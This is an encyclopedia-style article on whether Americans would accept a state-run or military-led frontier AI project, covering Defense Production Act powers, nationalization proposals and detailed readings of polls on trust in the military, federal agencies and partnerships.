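# Public legitimacy of a state-run or military-led frontier AI project

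## What a state-run AI project is, and what public consent to one means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these systems.

A state-run project is one in which a government, through any of its agencies, owns or directs frontier AI development. It is military-led if the armed forces or the defense department command or fund it. Such projects exist mostly as forecasts and proposals, so arguments about them rely on older state projects, above all the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, and on polls about something respondents have never seen. Whether a government could take charge of frontier AI is partly a legal question. Whether citizens would accept it, and whether their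 acceptance would change how safely the project ran, are separate questions that have been studied less.

### The forms, from least to most state control

| Form | Who owns the models | What the government controls |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on private laboratories | The company | Requirements on matters such as security, testing or release |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | The company | Which orders the company accepts, in what order, and perhaps on what terms |
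| Public shareholding | The company, with the state as part owner | Whatever votes, board seats or vetoes come with the shares |
| Public-private partnership | Depends on the contract | Goals, funding, security and access to the results |
| Civilian government laboratory | The state | The whole program, through a civilian agency and its budget |
| Single military or intelligence project | The state | The whole program, through a chain of command and largely in secret |

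The order is rough, because a small shareholding without votes gives a government less say than a strict license does. Nationalization is the transfer of a company's ownership or control to the state, in whole or in part. It can begin with a shareholding and is complete once the state holds the models and employs or directs the people who build them.

American policy in late 2026 sits near the top of the table. In September, when the White House announced an executive order and an accord with industry, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described what amounted to a licensing system, under a framework that the administration had not published.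 Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want firmer conditions. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, they argue that the laboratories' security is a national responsibility, too important to leave to the companies as a business decision.

### The Defense Production Act as a legal route

The obvious statute for a president who wants more than conditions is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. The Biden administration used Title VII to make AI companies report on their training runs and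 safety tests, under an executive order that has since been rescinded.

Title I goes much further. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers within it. The first puts the government ahead of other customers for a product that a company already sells, and agencies use it routinely. The second lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate its services on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. Officials used this second power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but have hardly used it since, so its limits are unknown.

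Rozenshtein was writing in February 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which restricts what the military may do with its model Claude. (Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the threat within days in favor of other measures.) Whether the act authorizes an order depends on what the government demands. If it demands the same model without the contract clauses that forbid certain uses, officials can argue that the product is unchanged and only the terms of sale differ. The company can argue that the restrictions are part of the service, that it sells no unrestricted version, and that the regulations normally let firms refuse orders for things they do not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government in this case.

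An order to retrain the model to remove its safeguards is harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and courts have grown wary of agencies that find vast powers in vague statutory language. The order also raises a free-speech problem, because it would compel the company to express values it rejects if training choices count as expression. The law on that point is unsettled. But the government may never need to win the case, since a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behavior. The state then gains influence over a laboratory without a decision by any court or legislature. The defense official Emil Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

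The Defense Production Act does not let a president take ownership of a company. The original Title II came closer by allowing the government to requisition materials, property and facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. That title lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to testimony from the Congressional Research Service (2024). Nationalization would need another authority, most likely a new law.

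Most of what remains of the Defense Production Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. A stopgap law moved the date from September 30, according to the Congressional Record, and the president signed it in early September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. A House bill would extend the act by five years, restrict the Title I priority power to declared emergencies and disasters, and limit the use of the act to buy shares in companies. The bill left committee in April on a vote of 41 to 0, but it had no Senate counterpart as of August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

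### Why people propose state projects

The best-known forecast came in 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a skilled person can. He pictured the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. The arrangement might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and need not be outright nationalization.

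His main argument was security. He thought that no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its models, and that only a state had the powers and infrastructure needed for the vetting, monitoring and physical protection of data centers. His argument about rivalry with other states depended on this security, because a country could lose its lead if a rival stole its models. He also wanted a chain of command. Democracies had long ago decided that elected governments should control the military, and he saw no reason why a chief executive should control very advanced AI if it turned out to be the most powerful weapon in existence.

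He was less sure about safety. Companies in a race find it hard to stop and check their work, while a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to proceed more cautiously. But he conceded that he was not confident a government would handle the job competently; he only thought the alternative was worse. He hardly treated public benefit as a reason for state control, because he expected private firms to develop the civilian uses once the dangerous period had passed. Supporters of public shareholding, by contrast, start from public benefit and want citizens to share in the profits or have a say in what the systems are for.

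*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a "US National Project" with lightly regulated private development and argues against the national project. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, and they would prefer an international halt over either option. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases. They rate the risk of misuse as low for a national project and high for private development, since one guarded project leaks less than several commercial ones. They rate the risks of war and of lasting entrenchment of bad rulers or values as high for a national project and middling for private development. These ratings are the two researchers' judgments, but they show fairly well where the disagreement lies. A state project can keep models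 away from criminals and terrorists, but the rest of its safety case depends on whether a government racing China would slow down when its scientists were worried, and on who could stop that government from misusing what it had built.

Proponents of a rival forecast, which they call soft nationalization, expect the government to gain control of private laboratories gradually rather than through a single Project. As its security worries grow, it would add one measure at a time until regulation became control. The measures might include resident inspectors, advance approval of large training runs, or government seats on company boards. A full takeover would be the last resort, because the laboratories are tied to some of the largest companies in the world, whose shareholders would fight it, and because officials could get most of what they wanted with less trouble.

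Events up to December 2026 fit this forecast better than the merger Aschenbrenner predicted, although his dates have not yet passed. Gradual control also makes public consent harder to find. Voters and legislators can debate a bill to found a national AI laboratory, but a series of inspections, licenses and board seats may never give them a decision that large to debate.

### Two senses of legitimacy, and three sources of it

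Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command concerns normative legitimacy, in this case who has the right to hold a certain kind of power. He argued that constitutions, courts and elected governments had proved themselves over centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies had failed the first time they were tested. Philosophers use "normative legitimacy" to mean whether an institution has the right to rule or decide, judged by reasons. Perceived legitimacy is whether people believe it has that right.

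Legal authority and public acceptance do not always go together. Congress could establish a military AI project by a proper vote, and most of the country might still regard it as a power grab. A popular president could also take over a laboratory without legal authority and have broad public approval. Surveys are evidence only of public acceptance, so majority support for a takeover would not show that it was lawful or wise.

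People may accept an institution because of who had a say in it, because of what it delivers, or because of how it works. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the first two input and output legitimacy. He applied the distinction to the European Union, which had to justify itself largely by results because its voters had little direct control over it. Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the EU, added the third, which she calls throughput legitimacy, or more plainly process legitimacy, because it concerns what happens between input and output.

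A state AI project might gain input legitimacy from an election in which the candidates had taken sides on it, followed by open hearings and a vote in Congress. Process legitimacy might come from published rules on who can approve a training run, with an inspector outside the agency who checks that officials follow them. The unpublished framework that Conner describes has weak process legitimacy, whatever its contents, because outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. Output legitimacy would have to come from results, such as a model that finds flaws in hospital software before criminals do.

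In Schmidt's view, a scrupulous process cannot make up for a policy that fails or that nobody voted for, but a corrupt or incompetent process can undermine both input and output legitimacy. Output legitimacy is also hard for the public to judge in this field. The results that matter most may be thefts and accidents that never happen, and if the project is secret, the public sees only the successes that the government chooses to announce.

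### What counts as consent

Consent here means informed public acceptance given through elections, laws or other procedures. People cannot accept or refuse a program they have never heard of, so a lack of protest against a classified program is little evidence of consent. Approval after the fact is not consent either, because it comes too late for people to refuse the program. Americans, for example, learned of the Manhattan Project only after it had produced a bomb.

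General trust in an institution is the easiest of these to mistake for consent, because pollsters measure it every year. But that trust does not automatically extend to new tasks the institution takes on. Someone may have great confidence in the army's ability to fight and still not want it to run the AI model her doctor uses.

How much the public must know to consent to a state-run AI project is debatable. Legislators seem able to consent on voters' behalf to details such as the layout of a data center. Voters elect them, and some sit on intelligence committees that review classified budgets no one expects citizens to read. A defender of secrecy could argue that a few dozen members of Congress can consent to an entire secret project in the same way. That is much less convincing for the project's existence and purpose, because voters who do not know it exists cannot hold anyone to account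 for approving it.

### What a poll can show about a project that does not exist

Few people have thought much about who should run frontier AI. A survey question may be the first they have heard of the matter, but they tend to answer it anyway. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion, although no such act existed. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

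Opinions this weak change with the wording of the question. Donald Rugg reported an early case in 1941: 62% of Americans in one sample said that the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46% in a comparable sample said that it should "forbid" them. "Nationalizing AI companies" and "putting dangerous AI under public control" could describe the same bill, but there is no reason to expect the same answers. Mentioning China could also change the answers. A poll's margin of error doesn't account for these effects, because it covers only chance variation in who was sampled. A split-sample experiment, which gives random halves of the respondents different wordings, at least shows how large the effect is.

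Many surveys also leave out a "don't know" option. If 30% of the public favor a government AI laboratory, 20% oppose it and 50% have no view, a survey without that option would show 60% support, assuming the undecided split in the same proportion as everyone else. That result would hide the fact that half the public has no opinion for a government to rely on.

These problems affect comparisons less than they affect totals. If the same respondents, asked in the same words, prefer a civilian agency to the army or a company to both, the ranking is probably informative even where the exact percentages are not. Repeating a question over several years can show a trend, and adding conditions such as independent inspection can show what changes people's answers. No survey taken now can show how people would react to an actual project with a site, a budget and a particular president in charge, or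 to its first accident.

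## How far Americans trust the military, the intelligence agencies and civilian agencies

Every June, Gallup asks Americans whether they have a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little confidence in each of a list of institutions. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,001 adults, 61% gave one of the top two answers for the military, compared with 27% for the presidency, 20% for large technology companies and 9% for Congress. Far more Americans therefore have high confidence in the military than in the kind of company that now builds frontier AI, or in the politicians who would have to authorize and supervise a state project.

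A vote in Congress is one of the main ways the public could consent to a project, so its low rating is a problem, though a smaller one than it seems. Confidence in Congress has not risen above 13% since 2010, yet few people conclude that the laws passed in that time are invalid.

Confidence in the military reached 82% in 2003 and again in 2009, and was still 74% in 2018. It then fell, and has stayed between 60% and 62% since 2023. More recently, the share of people with very little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 32% to 41% in a single year, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*.

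The share of Americans with high confidence in the military, 61% overall, varied widely by party and age. It was 88% among Republicans, 61% among independents and 42% among Democrats. It was 45% among adults aged 18 to 34 and 72% among those aged 55 and over. These subgroups are small, so their margins of error are wider than the 4 points for the whole sample. One survey can't show whether young adults will grow more confident as they age. If they don't, a military-led project would lose support over time even if nothing went wrong.

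The parties are further apart on the presidency, in which 74% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats had high confidence. That gap would affect a civilian project too, since most federal agencies answer to the president.

### Why the Reagan survey gives a different figure

The Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute also polls Americans about the military every year, and its numbers look higher. *National Defense Survey* (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, 2025) found that 77% of 2,507 respondents had at least "some" confidence in the military in late 2025, including 49% who had "a great deal".

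Most of the difference comes from the answer scale. The Reagan total includes people who say "some", while Gallup's headline figure of 61% does not. Adding Gallup's "some" responses would raise its figure to 83%. Counted this way, the two polls also closely match on the presidency, at 44% in both, and on technology companies, at 58% in Gallup's poll and 59% in the Reagan survey. They still differ on Congress, at 43% in Gallup's poll and 30% in the Reagan survey, so the answer scale does not explain everything.

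The scale also affects how many people choose "a great deal", the top answer, which 49% chose in the Reagan survey and 35% in Gallup's. The Reagan pollsters report "some" as the next answer down, so people who would have told Gallup "quite a lot" have to choose between the two, and presumably many choose "a great deal". Gallup also interviewed everyone by telephone, while the Reagan pollsters reached 984 people by telephone and 1,523 online, and people sometimes answer a live interviewer differently from a web form.

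In the Reagan survey, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the military fell from 70% in 2018 to 41% in the latest round (Seck, 2026, *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*). Pollsters conducted that round just after the November 2026 midterm elections. The *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (Reagan Institute, 2026) found that the military is still the most trusted institution on its list, but fewer people are confident that it can stay above partisan politics.

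Gallup's flat results since 2023 don't necessarily contradict this. Someone who moves from "a great deal" to "quite a lot" of confidence still counts toward Gallup's headline figure. The latest Reagan interviews also took place five months after Gallup's, so opinion may have changed in between.

### The military, its department and the civilian agencies

A military-led AI project would belong to the Department of Defense, which has a politically appointed secretary and a very large procurement staff, whereas "the military" probably makes most people think of soldiers. For YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), 1,063 adult citizens from an online panel rated the trustworthiness of 25 federal bodies in February 2026. These included the department, the space agency NASA, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Central Intelligence Agency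 (CIA).

| Agency | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Net rating, Democrats | Net rating, independents | Net rating, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 52% | 12% | +49 | +32 | +43 |
| Department of Defense | 35% | 33% | −34 | −12 | +54 |
| NSA | 29% | 29% | −20 | −15 | +38 |
| CIA | 26% | 36% | −23 | −22 | +17 |

The net rating is the share of respondents who call an agency trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy. The rest chose "neither" or "don't know".

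On this measure the Department of Defense ranked 14th of 25, while the military ranked second of 17 institutions in Gallup's list. The questions are too different to subtract one result from the other, but the contrast suggests that the 61% overstates goodwill toward the department. NASA is the only one of the four that Democrats, independents and Republicans all rate clearly above zero.

The Department of Energy is missing from the table because YouGov did not ask about it. Gallup and the Pew Research Center also left it out of their 2025 agency surveys. The gap is unfortunate because the department owns the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and would be an obvious home for a civilian AI project. Many people would probably have no opinion of it, but that is a guess.

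NASA's lead over the Department of Defense also depends on the question. When Gallup asks how good a job each agency is doing, the two have scored about the same for years. In Gallup's *Government Agency Ratings Remain Largely Negative* (2023), 53% rated the Department of Defense excellent or good and 52% said the same of NASA. Both stood at 48% in Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025). People can think the Pentagon does its job well and still not find it trustworthy, and trustworthiness seems more relevant for a project with little outside scrutiny.

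The department's job rating has also fallen since then, reaching a new low in October (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year*), which implies a rating below 48%.

A civilian agency would still be part of the federal government, which 33% of Americans trusted and 47% did not in the spring of 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low* (2025). *Trust in government is sinking* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that trust in government has continued to fall, but that a record 65% of respondents now call most civil servants competent. A project visibly run by career scientists might benefit from this more favorable view of civil servants, though the surveys did not cover such a project.

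Distrust also extends to what the government publishes. In a companion survey, YouGov found that only 23% of Americans think all or most federal statistics are accurate, down from 36% in March 2025. Many people would probably doubt a secret project's announcements of its own successes from the start.

### The intelligence agencies

Americans rate the intelligence agencies higher for protecting the country than for protecting privacy. The University of Texas at Austin has surveyed opinion on the agencies since 2017. Slick, Nguyen and Busby's *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* found that 62% of Americans in 2024 considered them vital to protecting the nation, and only 5% thought the country no longer needed them. Most called them effective at preventing terrorist attacks (83%) and at learning the plans of hostile governments (80%). Fewer, 63%, thought them effective at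 keeping defense secrets from foreign governments, the skill an AI project would need most if its purpose were to stop model theft. Only 48% thought they effectively respected Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

These answers are compatible with YouGov's poor ratings for the NSA and the CIA, because people can believe that a spy agency is necessary and good at spying without calling it trustworthy. Deception is part of its work. But an agency with that reputation would have trouble reassuring the public about an AI system that could read everyone's messages.

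Respondents also disagreed about who should have primary responsibility for supervising the agencies. The National Security Council, which is part of the White House, was chosen by 28%, Congress by 22%, the agencies' own directors by 21%, the courts by 13% and the president by 11%. A secret AI project that relied on a few congressional committees to consent on the public's behalf would therefore depend on an institution that about a fifth of the public chose for this role. Respondents agreed much more about secrecy. About two-thirds, including majorities of both parties, thought the agencies could share more with the public and remain just as effective.

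### When the presidency changes party

*Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (Kiley and Cerda, 2025) compares the shares of Republicans and Democrats with a favorable view of various agencies in the summers of 2024 and 2025, before and after a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. The Pew survey covered 3,554 adults, and the party figures include people who lean toward a party.

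| Agency | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 33% | 51% | 55% | 28% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 41% | 68% | 57% | 26% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 33% | 51% | 68% | 47% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 33% | 40% | 78% | 69% |

Favorable views of the Justice Department fell from 43% to 39% overall, a small drop that barely reflects how many of its supporters and critics switched sides. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports a newer Pew figure of 40%.

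Views of the Department of Defense moved in the same way. In September 2024, 50% of Americans rated it excellent or good, according to Gallup (2024), but fewer than half of Republicans did. A year later, Gallup reported that 74% of Republicans and about a quarter of Democrats gave it those ratings. In 2023, under President Biden, Democrats had rated 15 of 16 agencies more highly than Republicans did.

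Part of this may be a reasonable response to real changes. New presidents appoint new leaders, who change what agencies do. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *MAGA loves the deep state now*, makes this case about the FBI. In a 2022 Gallup poll Democrats rated it 50 points higher than Republicans did, and by April 2026 Republicans were 34 points ahead in a poll for the magazine The Argument. Yank-Jacobs thinks the swing is too large for an ordinary change of administration and attributes it to the loyalists whom President Trump installed and the agents whom he forced out. (The two polls asked different questions, one about job performance and one about favorability, so the size of the swing is uncertain.)

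The Texas surveys suggest that loyalty to the president also matters a good deal. In 2020, under Trump, 79% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats thought the intelligence agencies were effective in helping the president make sound foreign policy. In 2024, under Biden, 54% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought so. The public sees almost nothing of this work. Slick and colleagues conclude that people were probably judging it by their opinion of the president. If so, the public's view of a classified AI project would depend even more on who was in the White House, since people would have little else to judge it by.

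If Congress set up an AI project in the Department of Defense in 2027, most Republicans would support it at first and most Democrats would distrust it, going by the pattern of 2025. If a Democrat then won the presidency in 2028, many in both parties would switch after the inauguration. Total support might stay near half throughout, so a poll that reported only the total would miss the shift. The new president's voters would have spent two years distrusting the people who ran the project, and they might well expect a purge or a cancellation. Republicans would start to worry about a president they had voted against controlling a powerful AI. Each party would have consented to the project only while its own side controlled it.

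Most of Gallup's October 2026 ratings of Cabinet departments were down, and support had also declined among Republicans, the president's party (Chalfant, 2026, *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds*).

In Pew's 2025 survey, both parties viewed NASA, the National Weather Service and the National Park Service more favorably than unfavorably. Views of the Federal Reserve changed little from 2024 to 2025. About 60% of Democrats viewed it favorably in both years, and the share of Republicans who did rose only from 35% to 41%. Its governors serve long terms and set interest rates without taking orders from the president, so this gives some support to putting an AI project under a board whose members serve longer than a president. But the parties still disagree about the Federal Reserve, and the popular agencies do work that few people object to. The Centers for Disease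 Control and Prevention was not much of a partisan issue either until its advice began to affect everyone's daily life during the pandemic. Running an AI project could make NASA a partisan issue too.

### From trusting the military to letting it build AI

An advocate of a military-led project could still argue that the public's confidence in the military amounts to permission. People who know little about a question often go by their trust in whoever is in charge. Americans trust the military more than the presidency, Congress or the technology companies, so it is reasonable to expect a military project to meet less resistance at first than one run from the White House.

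However, Gallup's finding on confidence in the military is very weak evidence that people want the military to build AI. Small business ranks highest on Gallup's list, at 67%, but that doesn't show that people want small businesses to take over frontier AI. Gallup asks about each institution separately and does not mention any task. A respondent who has a great deal of confidence in the military may be thinking of its courage or discipline, or of a relative who served.

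Confidence in the military varies by task. In the 2025 Reagan survey, 81% were confident that the military could keep the country safe, and 71% that it could win a war overseas. Confidence was lowest, at 64%, in its ability to prevent a cyberattack from another country. Aschenbrenner's main argument for a state project is that it would protect models from theft, a task close to the one in which the public has least confidence. Only 27% of the same respondents thought it was a good idea to integrate more AI into military systems, and 47% said it was too soon to tell.

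Confidence in the military may also depend on how limited its current job is. In the 2025 survey, 67% thought it could act professionally and nonpolitically. A military that ran the country's most capable AI would have to decide who could use it and what the AI would refuse to do, possibly for schools, newspapers and election campaigns as well as for soldiers. The military would find it hard to make those decisions without seeming to take sides, and it could lose some of the trust that had made it look like a good choice. To find out whether people would accept the military in that role, pollsters have to ask about AI specifically and name the alternatives.

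## Whom the public would trust to run the most capable AI: the RAND survey

In March and April 2025, researchers at RAND, a nonprofit institute that does much of its work for the US government, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analyzes the answers. RAND started the work itself and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts, according to RAND's companion report, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

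Most polls on the subject ask who should regulate AI. This question is unusually useful because it asks about operating AI, which is closer to what a state-run project would do. It isn't a clean measure, though, because respondents had already been asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable systems. On that question, 78% rated the importance at least 6 out of 10. Some probably still had oversight in mind when they answered the later question, and Sargent and colleagues treat the answers as preferences about oversight.

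### What people chose

Respondents picked one of seven answers, which appeared in random order: the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". "None of the above" was the most popular answer. The two kinds of partnership came next, ahead of the US government and private firms.

The companion report does not give the shares for this question, but the ranking limits what they can be. Three answers ranked above the US government, so fewer than a quarter of respondents can have chosen it. Sargent and colleagues add that more than half of the people who chose an answer other than "None of the above" chose one of the two partnerships. "None of the above" ranked above both partnerships, so it must have drawn more than 20% of respondents. At 20% or less, the partnerships would have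 drawn more than 40% between them, and at least one would have ranked above it.

Respondents could name only their favorite option, so some who chose a partnership might still accept a federal project, despite the low share for the US government. The options are also very broad. A "public-private partnership" could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, as in Aschenbrenner's comparison, or it could mean that companies run their own models under a government license. A "multinational partnership" could be a United Nations agency or the kind of closed project among a few allies that some planners have proposed. "The US government" covers both the army and a civilian laboratory.

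The way pollsters divide up the options also affects the results. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the technology industry was the most popular single answer, at 28%, but 61% chose some part of government (26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president). RAND offered one option for the US government and two for partnerships, which probably raised the combined share for partnerships.

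Support for partnerships may also weaken once people learn how much federal money is involved. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that voters are deeply skeptical of very large federal AI contracts, and a partnership on frontier AI would almost certainly involve such contracts.

### Worry about China and worry about oversight

Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression, a statistical model for choices among several options, to find out which people chose which answer. The model estimates how each attitude or characteristic changes the odds of choosing another answer over the baseline, "none of the above", with the other factors held constant. If 10 people choose the US government for every 30 who choose "none of the above", the odds are 1 to 3.

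One of the attitudes was concern about China becoming the world leader in AI. Each extra point of concern adds 0.135 to the logarithm of the odds of choosing the US government, which multiplies the odds by about 1.14. The total effect depends on the length of the scale. The companion report gives a scale of 0 to 10 for a similar question about American leadership. If the China question used the same scale, the odds would be about 3.9 times as high for the most concerned people as for the least concerned. In the example above, the US government would go from 10 supporters for every 30 people choosing "none of the above" to about 39.

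| Attitude | Answer compared with "none of the above" | Added to log-odds per point | Odds multiplied over nine points (1 to 10) | Odds multiplied over ten points (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about Chinese leadership | US government | 0.135 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Importance of monitoring AI | US government | 0.111 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Importance of monitoring AI | Multinational partnership | 0.208 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
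| Importance of monitoring AI | Private firms | −0.097 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

These multipliers are not changes in the share of people choosing an answer. They also compare each answer only with "none of the above". To compare the US government with a multinational partnership, one has to divide one multiplier by the other. For the importance of monitoring, that gives 3.0 divided by 8.0, or about 0.4. People who care most about monitoring are thus more likely than others to choose the US government over "none of the above", but they lean even more toward a multinational partnership. Concern about China has the opposite effect, and over ten points it multiplies the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership by about six. (Both comparisons are simple arithmetic on the published coefficients, with no significance test of their own.)

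This makes it awkward to defend a national project on grounds of both rivalry and safety. The people most worried about China are the natural supporters of such a project, but those most worried about oversight would rather see several countries involved, and many people worry about both.

The regression shows only which attitudes go together, not whether a government could win support by talking about China more. An older experiment suggests that this might not work. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018, with funding from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the foundation Good Ventures. Some respondents, chosen at random, read an argument that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. It made no measurable difference to their support for more investment in military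 AI. Others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and their support for that investment was slightly lower.

Generation, income and sex made no significant difference to the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". However, men were more likely than women to choose private firms or either kind of partnership, and every older generation was more likely than Generation Z to choose private firms. The model omits party affiliation, a serious gap because trust in federal agencies changes considerably when the presidency changes hands. The interviews took place two to three months after President Trump returned to office, so many Democrats may have been rejecting his administration rather than government control in general.

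### Whether "none of the above" means no opinion or no trust

Sargent and colleagues read "none of the above" as the answer of people who had no opinion or preferred not to give one. The list had no "don't know" option, so undecided people had few other ways to answer. The regression also gives this reading some support, because people who rated American leadership in AI as more important were more likely to choose every other answer, including a foreign government, over "none of the above". Valuing American leadership is unlikely to make someone trust a foreign government, so a more likely explanation is that people who care about the subject tend to pick one of the named options.

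But someone who had read the list and trusted nobody on it would also choose "none of the above". Zhang and Dafoe's survey separated distrust from ignorance. It asked respondents to rate their confidence in various bodies to develop AI in the public's best interests, and the possible answers included both "no confidence" and "I don't know". Each person rated five bodies drawn at random from a longer list. The figures below come from the full results in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

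| Body | A great deal or a fair amount of confidence | Not too much or no confidence | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| US military | 49% | 38% | 12% |
| Technology companies | 44% | 43% | 12% |
| International research organization, such as CERN | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| NSA | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| CIA | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| US civilian government | 30% | 57% | 14% |

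About four times as many people had little or no confidence in the civilian government as answered "don't know." That answer was more common for less familiar bodies, such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, and reached 23% for OpenAI, which the survey then described as a nonprofit. It therefore seems unlikely that most of the people who rejected the US government in RAND's survey had no view of it.

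The comparison is limited because these ratings don't show how many people distrusted all the bodies at once, which is what "none of the above" would mean if it expressed distrust. Rating one body is also easier than choosing among seven answers. In another 2018 survey, which Zhang and Dafoe cite, half of Americans did not know or would not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. Some respondents may also have been inattentive, and the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* links inattention to a form of non-response elsewhere in the 2018 survey.

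People with no opinion and people who distrust every option probably both chose "none of the above". Finding out how many of each there were would take a new survey with separate answers for "I don't know" and "I trust none of these". Neither group has given its consent, but the difference would matter to a government planning a project. People without an opinion might come to support it after a public debate, or follow their party, while those who distrust every option would want to see safeguards first and might not believe in them.

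### The military's lead in 2018

Unlike RAND, Zhang and Dafoe asked about the military separately, and it did better than the civilian government, by 49% to 30%. This is better evidence of public trust in a military-led project than Gallup's general question about confidence, because respondents were asked specifically about AI.

This is still fairly weak evidence. Respondents had just read a description of AI with examples such as blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer, more than four years before ChatGPT came out. They did not have to choose between the military and other institutions, so they could express confidence in both the army and a university. General confidence in the military has fallen since 2018. University researchers did as well as the military, so the same figures could support a civilian laboratory run by scientists.

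The label "civilian government" may have lowered the civilian side's score, since it probably made people think of politicians. Even the CIA scored higher. A named agency with a good reputation, such as NASA, might have done much better.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked whom people trusted to *manage* the development and use of AI, which is closer to setting the rules. Only 27% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the federal government, compared with 42% for technology companies. The survey suggests that Americans in 2018 were fairly comfortable with the military building AI, but it cannot show whether they wanted officers to decide how everyone else used it, because the question about managing AI did not include the military.

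### Regulating AI and running it

Support for government regulation is much broader than the RAND result might suggest. In early 2026, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI (Gioino, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, 2026). A poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026).

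Fewer than a quarter of RAND's respondents chose the US government to manage and operate the systems. Part of this gap comes from the format, since a proposal that people can accept or reject usually gets more support than one of seven competing answers. But regulating the systems is also a different role from running them. A person can want a strict regulator because she distrusts whoever runs the systems, and a government that ran them would have to regulate itself.

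The closest thing to support for public operation comes from a poll by Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 50% of respondents preferred public AI infrastructure and 37% preferred private companies when made to choose. But "infrastructure" could mean little more than publicly owned computers, so the result doesn't establish public support for the state building frontier models.

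Fathom's results also cast some doubt on the popularity of multinational partnerships. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, also found majority support for cooperation among countries in developing AI. But only 49% of Fathom's respondents chose international coordination, while 41% preferred that the United States keep full control of its AI. Support for coordinating a slowdown also dropped when respondents were told that the country would give up some control over its decisions. RAND's respondents were not told that a multinational partnership would involve any such loss of control.

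People may also value American leadership somewhat less than RAND's figures suggest. In RAND's survey, 72% rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that only about four in ten Americans called it extremely or very important in June 2026. The two surveys used different scales, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline.

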